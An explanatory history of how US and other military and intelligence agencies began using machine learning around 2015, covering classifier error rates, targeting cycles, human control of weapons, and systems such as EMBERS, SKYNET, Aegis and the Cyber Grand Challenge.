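# How military and intelligence agencies began using machine learning around 2015

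## Algorithms, decision loops and the agencies that used them

Between about 2012 and 2017, military and intelligence agencies began to move machine learning from research programmes into systems that sort intelligence, nominate targets and advise commanders. A machine-learning program derives its rule for a task from examples instead of following one written by an engineer. The United States left the fullest public record of the change, and Britain, Israel, China and Russia left much less.

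Six agencies recur in that record. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects its government networks. GCHQ does the same work for Britain. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources, writes assessments for the president and runs covert operations, which in these years included drone strikes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery and makes maps. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does so for the intelligence agencies. Neither DARPA nor IARPA runs operations, so the existence of one of their programmes is evidence that they funded an idea, but not that any analyst used it.

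### Written rules and learned rules

Suppose a parcel depot wants to find undeclared lithium batteries. An engineer can write a rule that flags any parcel under two kilograms whose X-ray shows a dense rectangle of a certain size. Anyone can read that rule, dispute it, and work out in advance whether it will flag a given parcel.

The depot could instead have its staff open 50,000 parcels and record whether each held a battery. These records are the training labels. A learning program starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers, computes a score for each parcel's X-ray, compares the score with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the examples, the engineers freeze the numbers. The result is a classifier, a program that gives each item a score and uses it to sort the item into a category, here "battery" or "no battery". Nobody wrote the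 classifier's rule, and if the formula contains millions of numbers, nobody can simply read the rule from them. Errors in the labels carry over into the classifier, and it may also fail on parcels unlike the ones the staff opened.

For a long time, neither method worked well on images. The usual test of progress was the ImageNet challenge, a contest begun in 2010. Teams trained programs on more than a million labelled pictures in over 1,000 categories, then had them name unlabelled ones. In 2012 a team won using deep learning for the first time. Deep learning passes the image through many layers of adjustable numbers loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. It did better partly because experts no longer had to specify the features that identify an object. Andrew Jenkins of the satellite-imagery company DigitalGlobe explained in *Machine Learning, Big Understanding*, a 2016 feature in the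 trade publication Trajectory Magazine, that an algorithm given many pictures of cars learns for itself which edges, colours and shapes mark a car. Jenkins called this process unsupervised, which is imprecise because somebody still has to label the cars.

Machine learning appealed to agencies with more imagery than their analysts could study, because a trained classifier could go through all of it and leave people a smaller pile to examine. Officials admitted they had a long way to go. In April 2016, Terry Busch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, rated his agency's machine learning at "about third grade". Several of the enthusiasts quoted in Trajectory Magazine had software to sell, so the article's complaints are more credible than its praise. Patrick Biltgen, of the contractor Vencore, described an airborne motion sensor that registered 50,000 moving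 objects in a city with fewer than 50,000 residents because it was picking up trees moving in the wind.

The other difficulty was getting enough labelled data. At a 2017 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Learning from Noisy, Adversarial Inputs*, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, said deep learning had made tremendous progress where large amounts of labelled data existed. But he warned that labelling is expensive and that many objects are so rare that there are too few pictures to learn from. An agency looking for a new type of missile launcher may have only a handful of examples, whereas ImageNet supplied plenty for every category.

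Machine learning is distinct from autonomy, though writers of the period often conflated the two. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, called a system automated if it follows fixed rules, and autonomous if it can compose and choose among courses of action to reach a goal. A learned classifier that only sorts photographs chooses no course of action, while a missile-defence gun may fire by itself using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The panel listed both rule-based decisions and learning from training data as already available, and "transparent decision logic" as likely to come soon.

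### How to count a classifier's errors

A score is not yet a decision. Someone must set a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item.

Suppose the depot handles 100,000 parcels a month, of which 100 hold an undeclared battery. The base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population searched, is 0.1 per cent. At the chosen threshold the classifier misses 10 of these 100 parcels, so its miss rate, the share of real targets it fails to flag, is 10 per cent. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless parcels, so its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent. The staff now have 1,089 parcels to open and will find 90 batteries. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real targets, is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8 per cent, even though the classifier sorted 99 per cent of all the parcels correctly.

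With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + f(1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of all parcels that hold a battery and get a flag. The denominator adds the share that hold none but get a flag. When targets are rare, 1 − b is close to one, so a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false alarm rate is below roughly the base rate multiplied by the share of targets caught. For the depot, that means a false alarm rate below about 0.09 per cent, less than a tenth of its current rate.

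Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more batteries. If the false alarm rate drops to 0.1 per cent and the miss rate climbs to 40 per cent, the staff open only about 160 parcels and precision rises to nearly 38 per cent, but 40 batteries go out with the post. The base rate can matter more than the threshold. At a depot where one parcel in ten holds a battery, the original classifier has a precision of 91 per cent.

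All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rates. A depot can measure them by opening parcels, but an agency searching for a courier who hides his work can seldom check whether the algorithm has picked out the right person. Skip McCormick, a CIA data scientist, told an industry forum in 2016 that there is no way to know whether an algorithm is any good without "ground truth", independently verified answers to measure it against.

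### Three cycles

Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle, a term Robert Glass and Philip Davidson introduced in the 1948 book *Intelligence Is for Commanders*. Officers plan what they need to know, collect material, process it into usable form (by translating or decrypting it, for instance), analyse it, and disseminate the result to the people who asked for it, whose next questions restart the cycle. Critics have long objected that real intelligence work is far less orderly.

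The targeting cycle, or kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), the American doctrine in force in 2015, divides the cycle into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing the available weapons, obtaining the commander's decision and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors first detect something of interest (find). Staff then establish what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and keep it under observation (track).

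The decision to attack comes in the "target" step, when staff check the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get approval. In the "engage" step, staff pass on the order and crews carry it out. Positive identification comes before both, in the "fix" step, although crews keep checking it during the engagement. The officer who approves a strike therefore relies largely on an identification that other people, or their software, have already made.

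That officer's time to think varies widely. For planned targets, the commander approves a ranked list before the mission. Dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during operations, normally happens within the current 24-hour period. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps alone, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

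The third cycle came from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who spent his retirement briefing officers on why armies win. Boyd argued in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* that a side wins by getting inside its adversary's loop of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop. A side that acts at a faster or less predictable rhythm is harder for its opponent to read. The opponent's mental picture then stops matching events, and the resulting confusion leads to its defeat.

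Planners usually remembered the four words of Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and the advice to be quick. The colleague who drew Boyd's diagram for him objected to that reading in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025). Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five pages of 319 earlier slides, and he didn't define it there. He defined it in a briefing he finished in January 1996, which was about how people build and revise a repertoire of practised, intuitive responses. The Defense Science Board's 2016 argument for autonomy was about decision speed, and it promised that American forces would be able to act inside an adversary's "operations cycle". Computers can shorten observation by processing sensor data faster, but a commander who misunderstands the situation will still make the wrong decision, only sooner.

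On the simple reading, the three cycles line up roughly as below, and an algorithm can enter at every line:

- Observe → collection → find: software steers sensors, picks out communications, flags an object in an image.
- Orient → processing and analysis → fix and track: software transcribes speech, links a phone to a person, follows a vehicle from frame to frame.
- Decide → dissemination and new direction → target: software ranks candidates, estimates damage, proposes a weapon.
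- Act → renewed collection, or an operation → engage and assess: software guides the weapon, compares images from before and after.

### In, on and out of the loop

The standard vocabulary for human control comes from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Two days later, the Pentagon issued a directive that, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, used "autonomous weapon system" for both of the last two kinds. The directive called the supervised kind "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch added that if supervision is limited enough, a person nominally on the loop is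 in effect out of it.

Terms such as "in the loop" are much less precise when they are applied to anything other than weapons. Jenkins spoke of "taking the human out of the loop" when he meant only that nobody had to tell the program what a car looks like. An analyst is in the loop when she decides that a flagged phone is a lead worth an afternoon's work. An official is also in the loop when he approves surveillance of that phone, making its number a tasked selector (an identifier whose communications the agency collects), as is a commander who approves a strike on the man carrying it. A mistake wastes time in the first case, invades somebody's privacy in the second, and kills someone in the third. Assurances that "a human is in the loop" therefore mean little without details of which decision the human makes and on what evidence.

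In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the many official scales of "levels of autonomy". The scales focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and they wrongly implied that a system stays at one level for a whole mission. The task force wanted designers to state which tasks the person would do and which the machine would do in each phase of a mission.

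### Timeline, 2012 to 2017

- July 2012: The Defense Science Board finds that US forces underuse proven autonomous functions, partly because operators do not trust them.
- Autumn 2012: A deep-learning entry wins the ImageNet challenge for the first time.
- 19 November 2012: Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.
- 21 November 2012: The Pentagon issues its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2013) reads as requiring, for now, a human in the loop for lethal force.
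- April 2013: Civil-society groups launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
- June 2013: Newspapers begin to publish documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA.
- November 2013: The 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agree to an experts' meeting in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.
- November 2014: Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announces the initiative behind the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to regain a military lead through technology.
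- May 2015: The Intercept publishes NSA slides on SKYNET, a program that scored phone records in search of couriers.
- July 2015: AI researchers publish an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- October 2015: AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, becomes the first to beat a professional at the board game Go.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
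- June 2016: The Defense Science Board publishes its second study, with evidence gathered up to August 2015, and urges the Pentagon to speed up.
- April 2017: Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work sets up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video.

### Positions and disputes

By 2015 the debate over military machine learning had three positions. Pentagon planners and their advisers wanted to adopt the technology quickly, before rivals did. Campaigners and many AI researchers wanted binding limits, up to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Others, including many government lawyers, held that existing law and the responsibility of commanders already covered any system engineers might build.

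Much of the dispute concerned four questions that evidence could in principle settle. Can a classifier find rare targets without producing so many false alarms that the real targets are hard to pick out? Does the person in the loop make the decision, or only approve the system's? Can anyone test a learning system adequately before using it? Who can check a system that an agency keeps secret?

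## What was in use by 2015 and what was still being tried

The word "deployed" is a poor guide to whether a system from this period was in regular use. The builders of one forecasting program called it deployed when its forecasts were emailed to the people scoring them. The table below uses three stricter categories. Operational systems were those that staff relied on in their ordinary work. Pilots ran on live data or had real users while still being evaluated. Research covers work in laboratories, contests and test ranges.

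The table also shows whether each system learned from examples or followed rules written by engineers. In several cases outsiders can't tell, because officials said only "algorithm" or "automation". The last column gives the kind of evidence, since a leaked document, an official's speech and a contractor's press release aren't equally trustworthy.

| System | Task | Status around 2015 | Rules or learning | Main public evidence |
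|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis and Phalanx (US), Iron Dome (Israel) | Shoot down incoming missiles, aircraft or rockets | Operational | Rules | Official and manufacturers' descriptions |
| Brimstone (Britain), Harpy (Israel) | Missiles that search for a type of target | Operational | Rules and stored signatures | Press and manufacturers |
| NSA speech search | Finds keywords in recorded calls | Operational | Learned | Leak |
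| NGA change detection | Flags what has appeared or vanished between images | Operational | Not disclosed | Official claim |
| Israeli social-media screening | Picks out possible lone attackers | Operational from late 2015 | Not disclosed | Official claims to the press |
| SKYNET (NSA) | Scores phone records in search of couriers | Tested on real records, operational use unclear | Learned | Leak |
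| EMBERS (IARPA) | Forecasts protests | Pilot | Both | Published results, scored by outsiders |
| CIA forecasting and video tagging | Predicts events, labels objects in video | Pilots | Learned, at least in part | Official claim |
| VIRAT (DARPA) | Searches drone video for activities | Research, moving to a testbed | Not disclosed | Official and contractor's claims |
| TRACE (DARPA) | Recognises ground targets by radar | Research | Learned | Official and contractor's claims |
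| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (US) | Finds a chosen ship among others | Flight tests | Not disclosed | Press and official claims |
| MonsterMind (NSA) | Blocks and answers cyberattacks | Reportedly in development | Not disclosed | Leaker's account |
| Cyber Grand Challenge (DARPA) | Finds and repairs software flaws | Research contest, final in 2016 | Mostly rules | Public contest |

### Forecasting protests from public data

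EMBERS has the fullest public record of any system in the table. It grew out of Open Source Indicators, a research programme that ran from April 2012 to April 2015, according to IARPA's *Automatically Anticipating and Detecting Significant Societal Events Using Publicly Available Data*. The programme's aim, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators*, was to "beat the news" by combining early signs of riots, epidemics and political crises from many public sources. "Open source" here means that anyone can obtain the data. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reported that three teams competed, led by Virginia Tech, BBN Technologies and Hughes Research Laboratory. Virginia Tech's team built EMBERS, which in November 2012 began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries.

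Latin America suited the method because it had protests every day to learn from, newspapers that covered them and a growing number of people on social media (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*).

The software collected about 15 gigabytes of material a day, including tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages and exchange rates. It then identified the places and dates the texts referred to. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, and those tended to come from people wealthy enough to own a smartphone, so the software also used the sender's profile and any place names in the message. It converted expressions such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates.

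Five separate models then made predictions from this material:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored any tweet that fewer than 20 people had passed on.
- The volume model counted 614 protest-related words and 192 phrases each day, added exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor and databases of political events, and estimated the probability of unrest by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.
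- The query-expansion model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, picked out the other words typical of those tweets, and searched again until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it discovered in this way that people were protesting about a shortage of toilet paper.
- The cascade model measured how calls to action spread from one Twitter user to the next.
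- The baseline model ignored current events. It took combinations of place, cause, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the past three months and predicted them again.

A last stage merged the results, deleted duplicates, filled in missing details from past events, replaced improbable cities with more likely ones nearby, and suppressed warnings with low predicted scores. About 40 warnings a day remained, each giving a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. One warning predicted a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by business people unhappy with economic policy.

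The system emailed its warnings to IARPA and to MITRE, whose analysts compiled a monthly list of real protests from newspapers. MITRE's involvement makes the results much more credible than a builder's own test. A warning could count as a match for a protest if it named the right country, arrived before the newspaper report, and gave a date within seven days of the real one. A computer then paired warnings with protests so as to make the total quality score as high as possible. Quality ran from 0 to 4:

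quality = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

The date score is 1 for the right day and falls by one seventh for each day of error. The location score, in the simpler of its two versions, gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The other two scores cover the reason for the protest and the group involved.

In the 2014 results, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.82, meaning that the system missed 18 per cent of real events. The average lead time was 8.88 days and the average quality score was 3.11. These are good figures, but a warning could score close to the average for quality with the wrong date and place. For example, a warning with the right cause and group that was two days out and named the wrong state would score about 3.05, made up of 0.71 for the date, 0.33 for the place, and 1 each for the cause and group. A precision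 of 0.69 therefore does not mean that 69 per cent of warnings named the right city and day. Lead time was measured to the date of the newspaper report, not to the protest itself.

The high base rate also helped. The ten countries together had hundreds of protests a month, so even an imprecise warning had a fair chance of matching one. In Brazil, the system caught every protest (a recall of 1.0), but more than half of its warnings matched no protest (a precision of 0.45). The baseline model, which used only recent history, scored 3.0 for quality in one month's comparison, as high as any other single model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested the whole system against a separate forecast based on past rates. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher for quality under the lenient matching rule, and a full point higher when the predicted and real locations had to be within 300 kilometres of each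 other. It was clearly better in months of upheaval such as June 2013, but in quiet months the simple forecast did about as well.

IARPA set targets for each year of the programme. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that at month 36 the system's average lead time was 9.76 days against a target of 7, and its precision was 0.87 against 0.80. Recall fell just short, at 0.79 against 0.80. The system missed the quality target at all three yearly checks, but it came closer each time and finished at 3.4 against 3.5.

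The EMBERS team published the system's failures as well as its scores. EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's mass protests in June 2013 but then forecast their growth. About 68 per cent of its alerts in that period came from the planned-protest model, so much of the forecasting consisted of quickly reading announcements. In December 2014 it forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico but missed the individual cities and the scale, perhaps because people were writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software couldn't read. In early 2015 the engineers replaced the component that recognised dates. Although EMBERS was known for machine learning, the new component relied on hand-written rules, and the engineers made the Portuguese rules by translating the Spanish ones. The translated rules worked badly, so EMBERS missed the sudden growth of the protests in Brazil that March.

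Muthiah and colleagues wrote that analysts in several branches of government used the alerts. Some wanted as many warnings as possible and filtered these themselves, while others wanted a few reliable ones for a particular country or hypothesis. The team could serve both by adjusting the threshold. It gave no example of a warning that had changed a decision, so the table lists EMBERS as a pilot. The team acknowledged that governments could abuse such forecasts, but argued that accountable institutions were the remedy and that dictators who knew what their citizens wanted might give up power more readily. The second argument is a hope, and police with a week's notice of a march could instead use it to suppress the protest.

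All of this used public data. As far as the public record shows, forecasting from intercepted communications was less advanced. According to IARPA's description of *Mercury*, a related programme, little research had examined whether foreign signals intelligence could be used to forecast events accurately and early.

### Speech, images and video

Speech recognition, which relies on models fitted to recorded speech, is the clearest case of machine learning in daily use. In May 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents Snowden had taken, that NSA analysts could search recorded phone calls for keywords. The documents described use in Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America. The automatic transcripts were rough, and a person still had to listen to the call.

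In Defense One's *The Pentagon's Cartographers Won't Be Robots Anytime Soon* (2015), NGA director Robert Cardillo said that locating tanks, missiles and ships in imagery was still "very hard" for computers. His agency did use change-detection software, which compares new images with old ones and flags whatever has appeared or vanished. He credited it with "some success" in the South China Sea, where China was building islands from dredged sand over an area too large for people to watch. He gave no error rates and did not say whether the software used machine learning. Software can also detect change without machine learning, by subtracting one image from another.

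Paul Weise, who analysed imagery for the Pentagon for over three decades, remembered many tools that were supposed to do the cartographer's job. Staff switched them off because correcting the mistakes took longer than doing the work by hand. Weise had since joined Lockheed Martin, which sells such systems, so he had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

DARPA had been funding tools to search drone video for years. VIRAT searched live video or thousands of hours of archived footage for short actions in a small area, such as the steps involved in burying a roadside bomb. A companion programme, PerSEAS, was meant to find suspicious combinations of actions across a wide area over a long period. It still needed development before field tests, according to Route Fifty's *New analysis tools help troops sift through mountains of video data* (2011). The contractor Kitware (2013) announced funding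 to connect VIRAT to an Air Force Research Laboratory "experimentation environment", a testbed rather than an operational system. A third DARPA programme, Mind's Eye, was also research. It aimed to recognise activity through cameras on small ground robots, according to Airforce Technology.

These efforts had not ended manual viewing by June 2017, when Cardillo told reporters that he still sent "a significant chunk" of his analysts to a dark room to watch monitors, according to C4ISRNET's *Intel officials pin high hopes on automation, artificial intelligence* (2017). He was looking for partners to automate the work, so he had a motive to stress the burden. But the Pentagon had set up Project Maven two months earlier to deal with the same video, and it is unlikely to have done so if VIRAT had solved the problem.

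Recognising targets in radar images was also still a research problem. A pilot attacking a mobile target had to fly close enough to identify it by eye. Radar can image the target from much farther away, but DARPA described the false alarm rate of both people and machines reading such images as "unacceptably high". Its TRACE programme aimed to develop a recognition system small enough to run on the aircraft. In July 2015 the company Deep Learning Analytics won a $6 million contract, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015) listed three goals: recognition on low-power aircraft, few false alarms in complex surroundings, and rapid learning of new targets from sparse data. The company had a prototype by the following May, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Develops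 DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* (2016). A contractor made this claim nine months into a 40-month contract and did not include error rates.

The NGA began using learned detectors in its work soon afterwards. Trajectory's *The Algorithm Age*, from early 2018, described analysts using bought-in algorithms to detect ships, aircraft, vehicles and flood water. Brian Bates, the NGA manager in charge, put their accuracy at about 70 per cent and said, "Right now we're crawling." That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it reflects missed objects, false alarms or both. In Trajectory's *Riding the Data Wave* (2017), Cardillo set a goal of automating 75 per cent of his analysts' tasks, and cited a tool called Beachfront that mapped the coastline of a river delta in under six minutes instead of five hours. A year later, Trajectory's *Destination* reported that algorithms had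 produced 75 per cent of the agency's 50 million indexed observations. A detector that marks every car in a port produces thousands of observations, so the figure is weak evidence of how far analysts relied on the software.

### The CIA's new directorate and its 137 pilots

On 1 October 2015 the CIA opened its Directorate for Digital Innovation, its first new directorate since 1963. The directorate could later house machine learning, but the CIA's announcement (2015) mentioned neither machine learning nor AI. In it, the agency promised to spread "digital and cyber capabilities" and to manage the careers of technical staff. Later accounts nonetheless often treat the opening as the moment the agency took up AI. The directorate combined the office that ran the agency's computers with its cyber capabilities and its open-source intelligence, according to FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate*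 (2015).

A year later, its head, Andrew Hallman, made a stronger claim. He said the agency could in some instances anticipate social unrest three to five days ahead, Nextgov reported in *CIA Can Anticipate Social Unrest ‘Three to Five Days’ Out* (2016). Hallman didn't name a country or give a hit rate or a count of false warnings. The claim may well be true, since EMBERS had done something similar in public. But "in some instances" could also describe a system that was usually wrong, and nobody outside the agency could check.

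In September 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, gave the best-known count of the agency's AI efforts, 137. Agence France-Presse called them "projects" in *Data-swamped US spy agencies put hopes on artificial intelligence* (2017), carried by Arab News. They ranged from predicting major events to tagging people and objects in video for analysts. Defense Daily's *CIA Closely Examining Artificial Intelligence* called them pilots and reported that the agency was not ready to use AI to support decisions. Meyerriecks explained that the evidence in the president's daily briefing has to connect to the conclusions, and that the CIA could not give leaders a recommendation if nobody understood "what happened in the middle".

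Asked about prediction, she said, "We have that in pockets", according to IBTimes UK's *CIA developing AI that could track your social media posts*. MeriTalk, an outlet covering government technology, reported that her colleague Sean Roche, of the digital directorate, also ruled out systems that the agency could not explain or be accountable for. These officials wanted more AI, so their admissions about its limits are reasonably credible. The count of 137 is weaker evidence because it covers anything from two data scientists with a test file to a tool close to adoption.

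### Weapons that fire by rule

Militaries gave machines the most authority in air and missile defence, and had done so for decades. Aegis, the American navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles, entered service in 1983. Its crew can set the conditions for an attack in advance, such as a contact's speed, height and course. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets those conditions unless somebody intervenes, which puts the person on the loop. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980 as a ship's last defence, can search for and track objects, determine whether they are threats, fire and check the result by itself. The army's Patriot missile batteries also have an automatic mode.

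Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. Human Rights Watch described it in *Losing Humanity* as a system that recommends a response to a human operator. The operator is in the loop but has only seconds to decide.

Predicting a rocket's path or detecting a threat to a warship does not require machine learning. A rocket's path follows from its speed and direction, and an object closing on a warship at several hundred metres a second is probably a threat. Engineers could write these rules in the 1970s because there were few kinds of target and they were physically distinctive.

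Some missiles also picked out their own targets, and John Markoff described several in the New York Times in November 2014. Israel's Harpy circled until an enemy radar switched on and then attacked it. Britain's Brimstone could search a designated area and tell tanks from cars and buses. The newest was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA and the American navy were developing with Lockheed Martin. In a 2013 test off California, a bomber launched one that lost contact with its operators halfway, as planned, and chose the correct ship out of three. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous because people had selected the target beforehand. The test is evidence of autonomy, but the Pentagon didn't publish the recognition method, so it's unclear whether the missile used machine learning.

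### Automated cyber defence

The case for removing people from decisions is strongest in computer networks, where an attack can finish before anybody reads the alert. In August 2014 James Bamford reported in Wired, from interviews with Snowden, that the NSA was developing a program called MonsterMind. It would monitor internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack and block it, and could also strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, so an automatic reply could hit a hospital, and that the program would need access to nearly all private communications entering the United States. The story rests on the word of Snowden, who had worked in the relevant part of the NSA, and it doesn't establish that the program ever ran.

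DARPA experimented in public with its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computers competed with no human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copies, and prove that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last, though it was ahead of some of them for part of the contest.

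The finalists relied mainly on two older techniques. One feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, and the other works out mathematically which inputs would reach a given line of code. DARPA had also simplified the operating system for the event. The event showed that a machine could complete the whole process, from finding a flaw to repairing it, under conditions much simpler than those on a military network.

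IARPA tried the more modest approach of predicting attacks. According to MeriTalk, IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, said that black-market prices for newly discovered software exploits gave early warning of large attacks, although the sales could not be traced to individual buyers.

### Israel, Britain, China and Russia

Israel has the best claim to an operational system that made predictions about individuals. From October 2015, Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings and car-rammings. Most of the attackers belonged to no organisation, so Israeli intelligence could not rely on its usual method of infiltrating a group and intercepting its orders. Instead, it searched social media for young people whose posts resembled those of earlier attackers. In April 2017 Haaretz, citing security officials, reported that Israel had arrested about 400 people identified as potential attackers and had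 given about 400 names to the Palestinian Authority.

The number of attacks fell during 2016, and officials gave the monitoring part of the credit. The arrests can't confirm this, because when the security services detain someone who has not yet acted, nobody can tell a prevented attack from a false alarm. Officials published neither an error rate nor a description of how much of the screening relied on machine learning rather than a list of keywords.

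The main evidence for Britain is a leaked 2011 manual of research problems in data mining, written for GCHQ by mathematicians at the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol. The website Boing Boing published it in February 2016. The manual covered how to train classifiers when reliable labels are scarce and how to analyse streams of metadata too large to store. It shows that GCHQ had people working on machine learning by 2011, but a list of unsolved problems is weak evidence of what GCHQ's analysts were using.

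China's record consists largely of announcements. Bloomberg reported in March 2016 that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group was developing software to predict terrorist acts by combining data on citizens' jobs, hobbies and spending. The contractor was describing a domestic security project and gave no results. The government's national AI plan, published in July 2017, set goals for 2030 and does not show what the army had in service.

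There is even less evidence about Russia. The South China Morning Post's *‘Human behaviour is data’* set its report on the CIA beside President Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, but Putin said this in September 2017 and described no system. Two months earlier, the arms maker Kalashnikov had announced a gun module that would use neural networks to identify targets and decide whether to engage. The company was advertising a product and offered no test results.

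### How much learning was in operational use

Five rows of the table describe systems in operational use. Two are weapons that followed rules, and for two more the agency has not disclosed the method. Only the NSA's speech search is known to have both used machine learning and been in routine use. It converted speech into text for an analyst to read. SKYNET would be far more serious if its scores guided operations, but the leaked slides do not show whether they did.

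The count is probably too low because Snowden's documents end in 2013, the agencies had no duty to announce what they adopted afterwards, and NGA change detection or Israel's screening may well have used machine learning. Even so, the admissions from the NGA and the CIA support the same conclusion as the table. Around 2015, the systems authorized to fire mostly ran on rules that engineers had written years earlier, while most known learned systems were still being tested as aids to analysts.

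## The case for adopting machine learning quickly

Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014, wanted the Pentagon to act before these experiments were finished. He became the chief advocate of the Third Offset Strategy, arguing mainly that future attacks would come too fast for people to fight off without help from machines. Intelligence officials had a separate reason to hurry, because their sensors collected more than analysts could look at.

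### The end of a 25-year lead

In Pentagon usage, an offset strategy uses better technology, and new ways of organising forces around it, to make up for an opponent's strengths, such as larger numbers. Work counted two earlier ones. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe. That threat was no longer believable once the Soviet Union had matched the US nuclear arsenal, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to replace the nuclear ones. These guided weapons, and the networks of sensors and command posts that directed them, kept the United States ahead for about 25 years.

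By 2015 Work thought this lead was disappearing. In September he called for a third offset to strengthen a weakened conventional deterrent, according to *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (Cronk, 2015). On 14 December he explained why at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank he had once led. He said Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*). In a war, American forces would have to cross an ocean under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, then fight an equally advanced opponent close to its own territory, under cyberattack and jamming throughout. Work wanted Russian and Chinese leaders to expect defeat even if they struck first, so that they would never start such a war.

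The most recent evidence Work gave came from eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they turned on their radios. Russian units also jammed GPS signals, which brought down Ukrainian drones. These reports show how quickly sensors and guns can work together, but they are weaker evidence for machine learning, because Work did not say the Russians had used it.

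### Machine speed and centaur chess

Some attacks leave a person almost no time to respond. In his November speech in California, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work listed cyberattacks, jamming, attacks on satellites and missiles arriving at Mach 6. A missile at that speed covers about two kilometres a second, so a crew that detects it 40 kilometres away has about 20 seconds. A year later, in the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he asked his audience to picture 60 missiles approaching a warship at two or three times the speed of sound. Sailors in the Second World War tracked incoming aircraft by writing on glass, but no crew could handle 60 missiles that way, so it would have to switch the Aegis system to automatic.

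But Aegis had offered an automatic mode since 1986 without machine learning, so the example supports only automation. Work had a better example in electronic warfare. When an American aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew could not counter it. They brought back a recording for engineers to study, and a countermeasure might follow later. Two DARPA programmes, ARC and BLADE, aimed to work out a response during the mission. A system that learns could do this where older automation could not, because nobody can write a rule in advance for a signal that nobody has seen.

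Work argued that people and computers together would beat either alone, and he did not want machines to take over the rest of the fighting. His favourite evidence was chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more, because two amateurs with three personal computers won it against grandmasters and supercomputers. Players call such a partnership a centaur. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) explains that the software advises and the person chooses the move. Work expected the same in war because, as he said in November, algorithms learn from old data and a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy.

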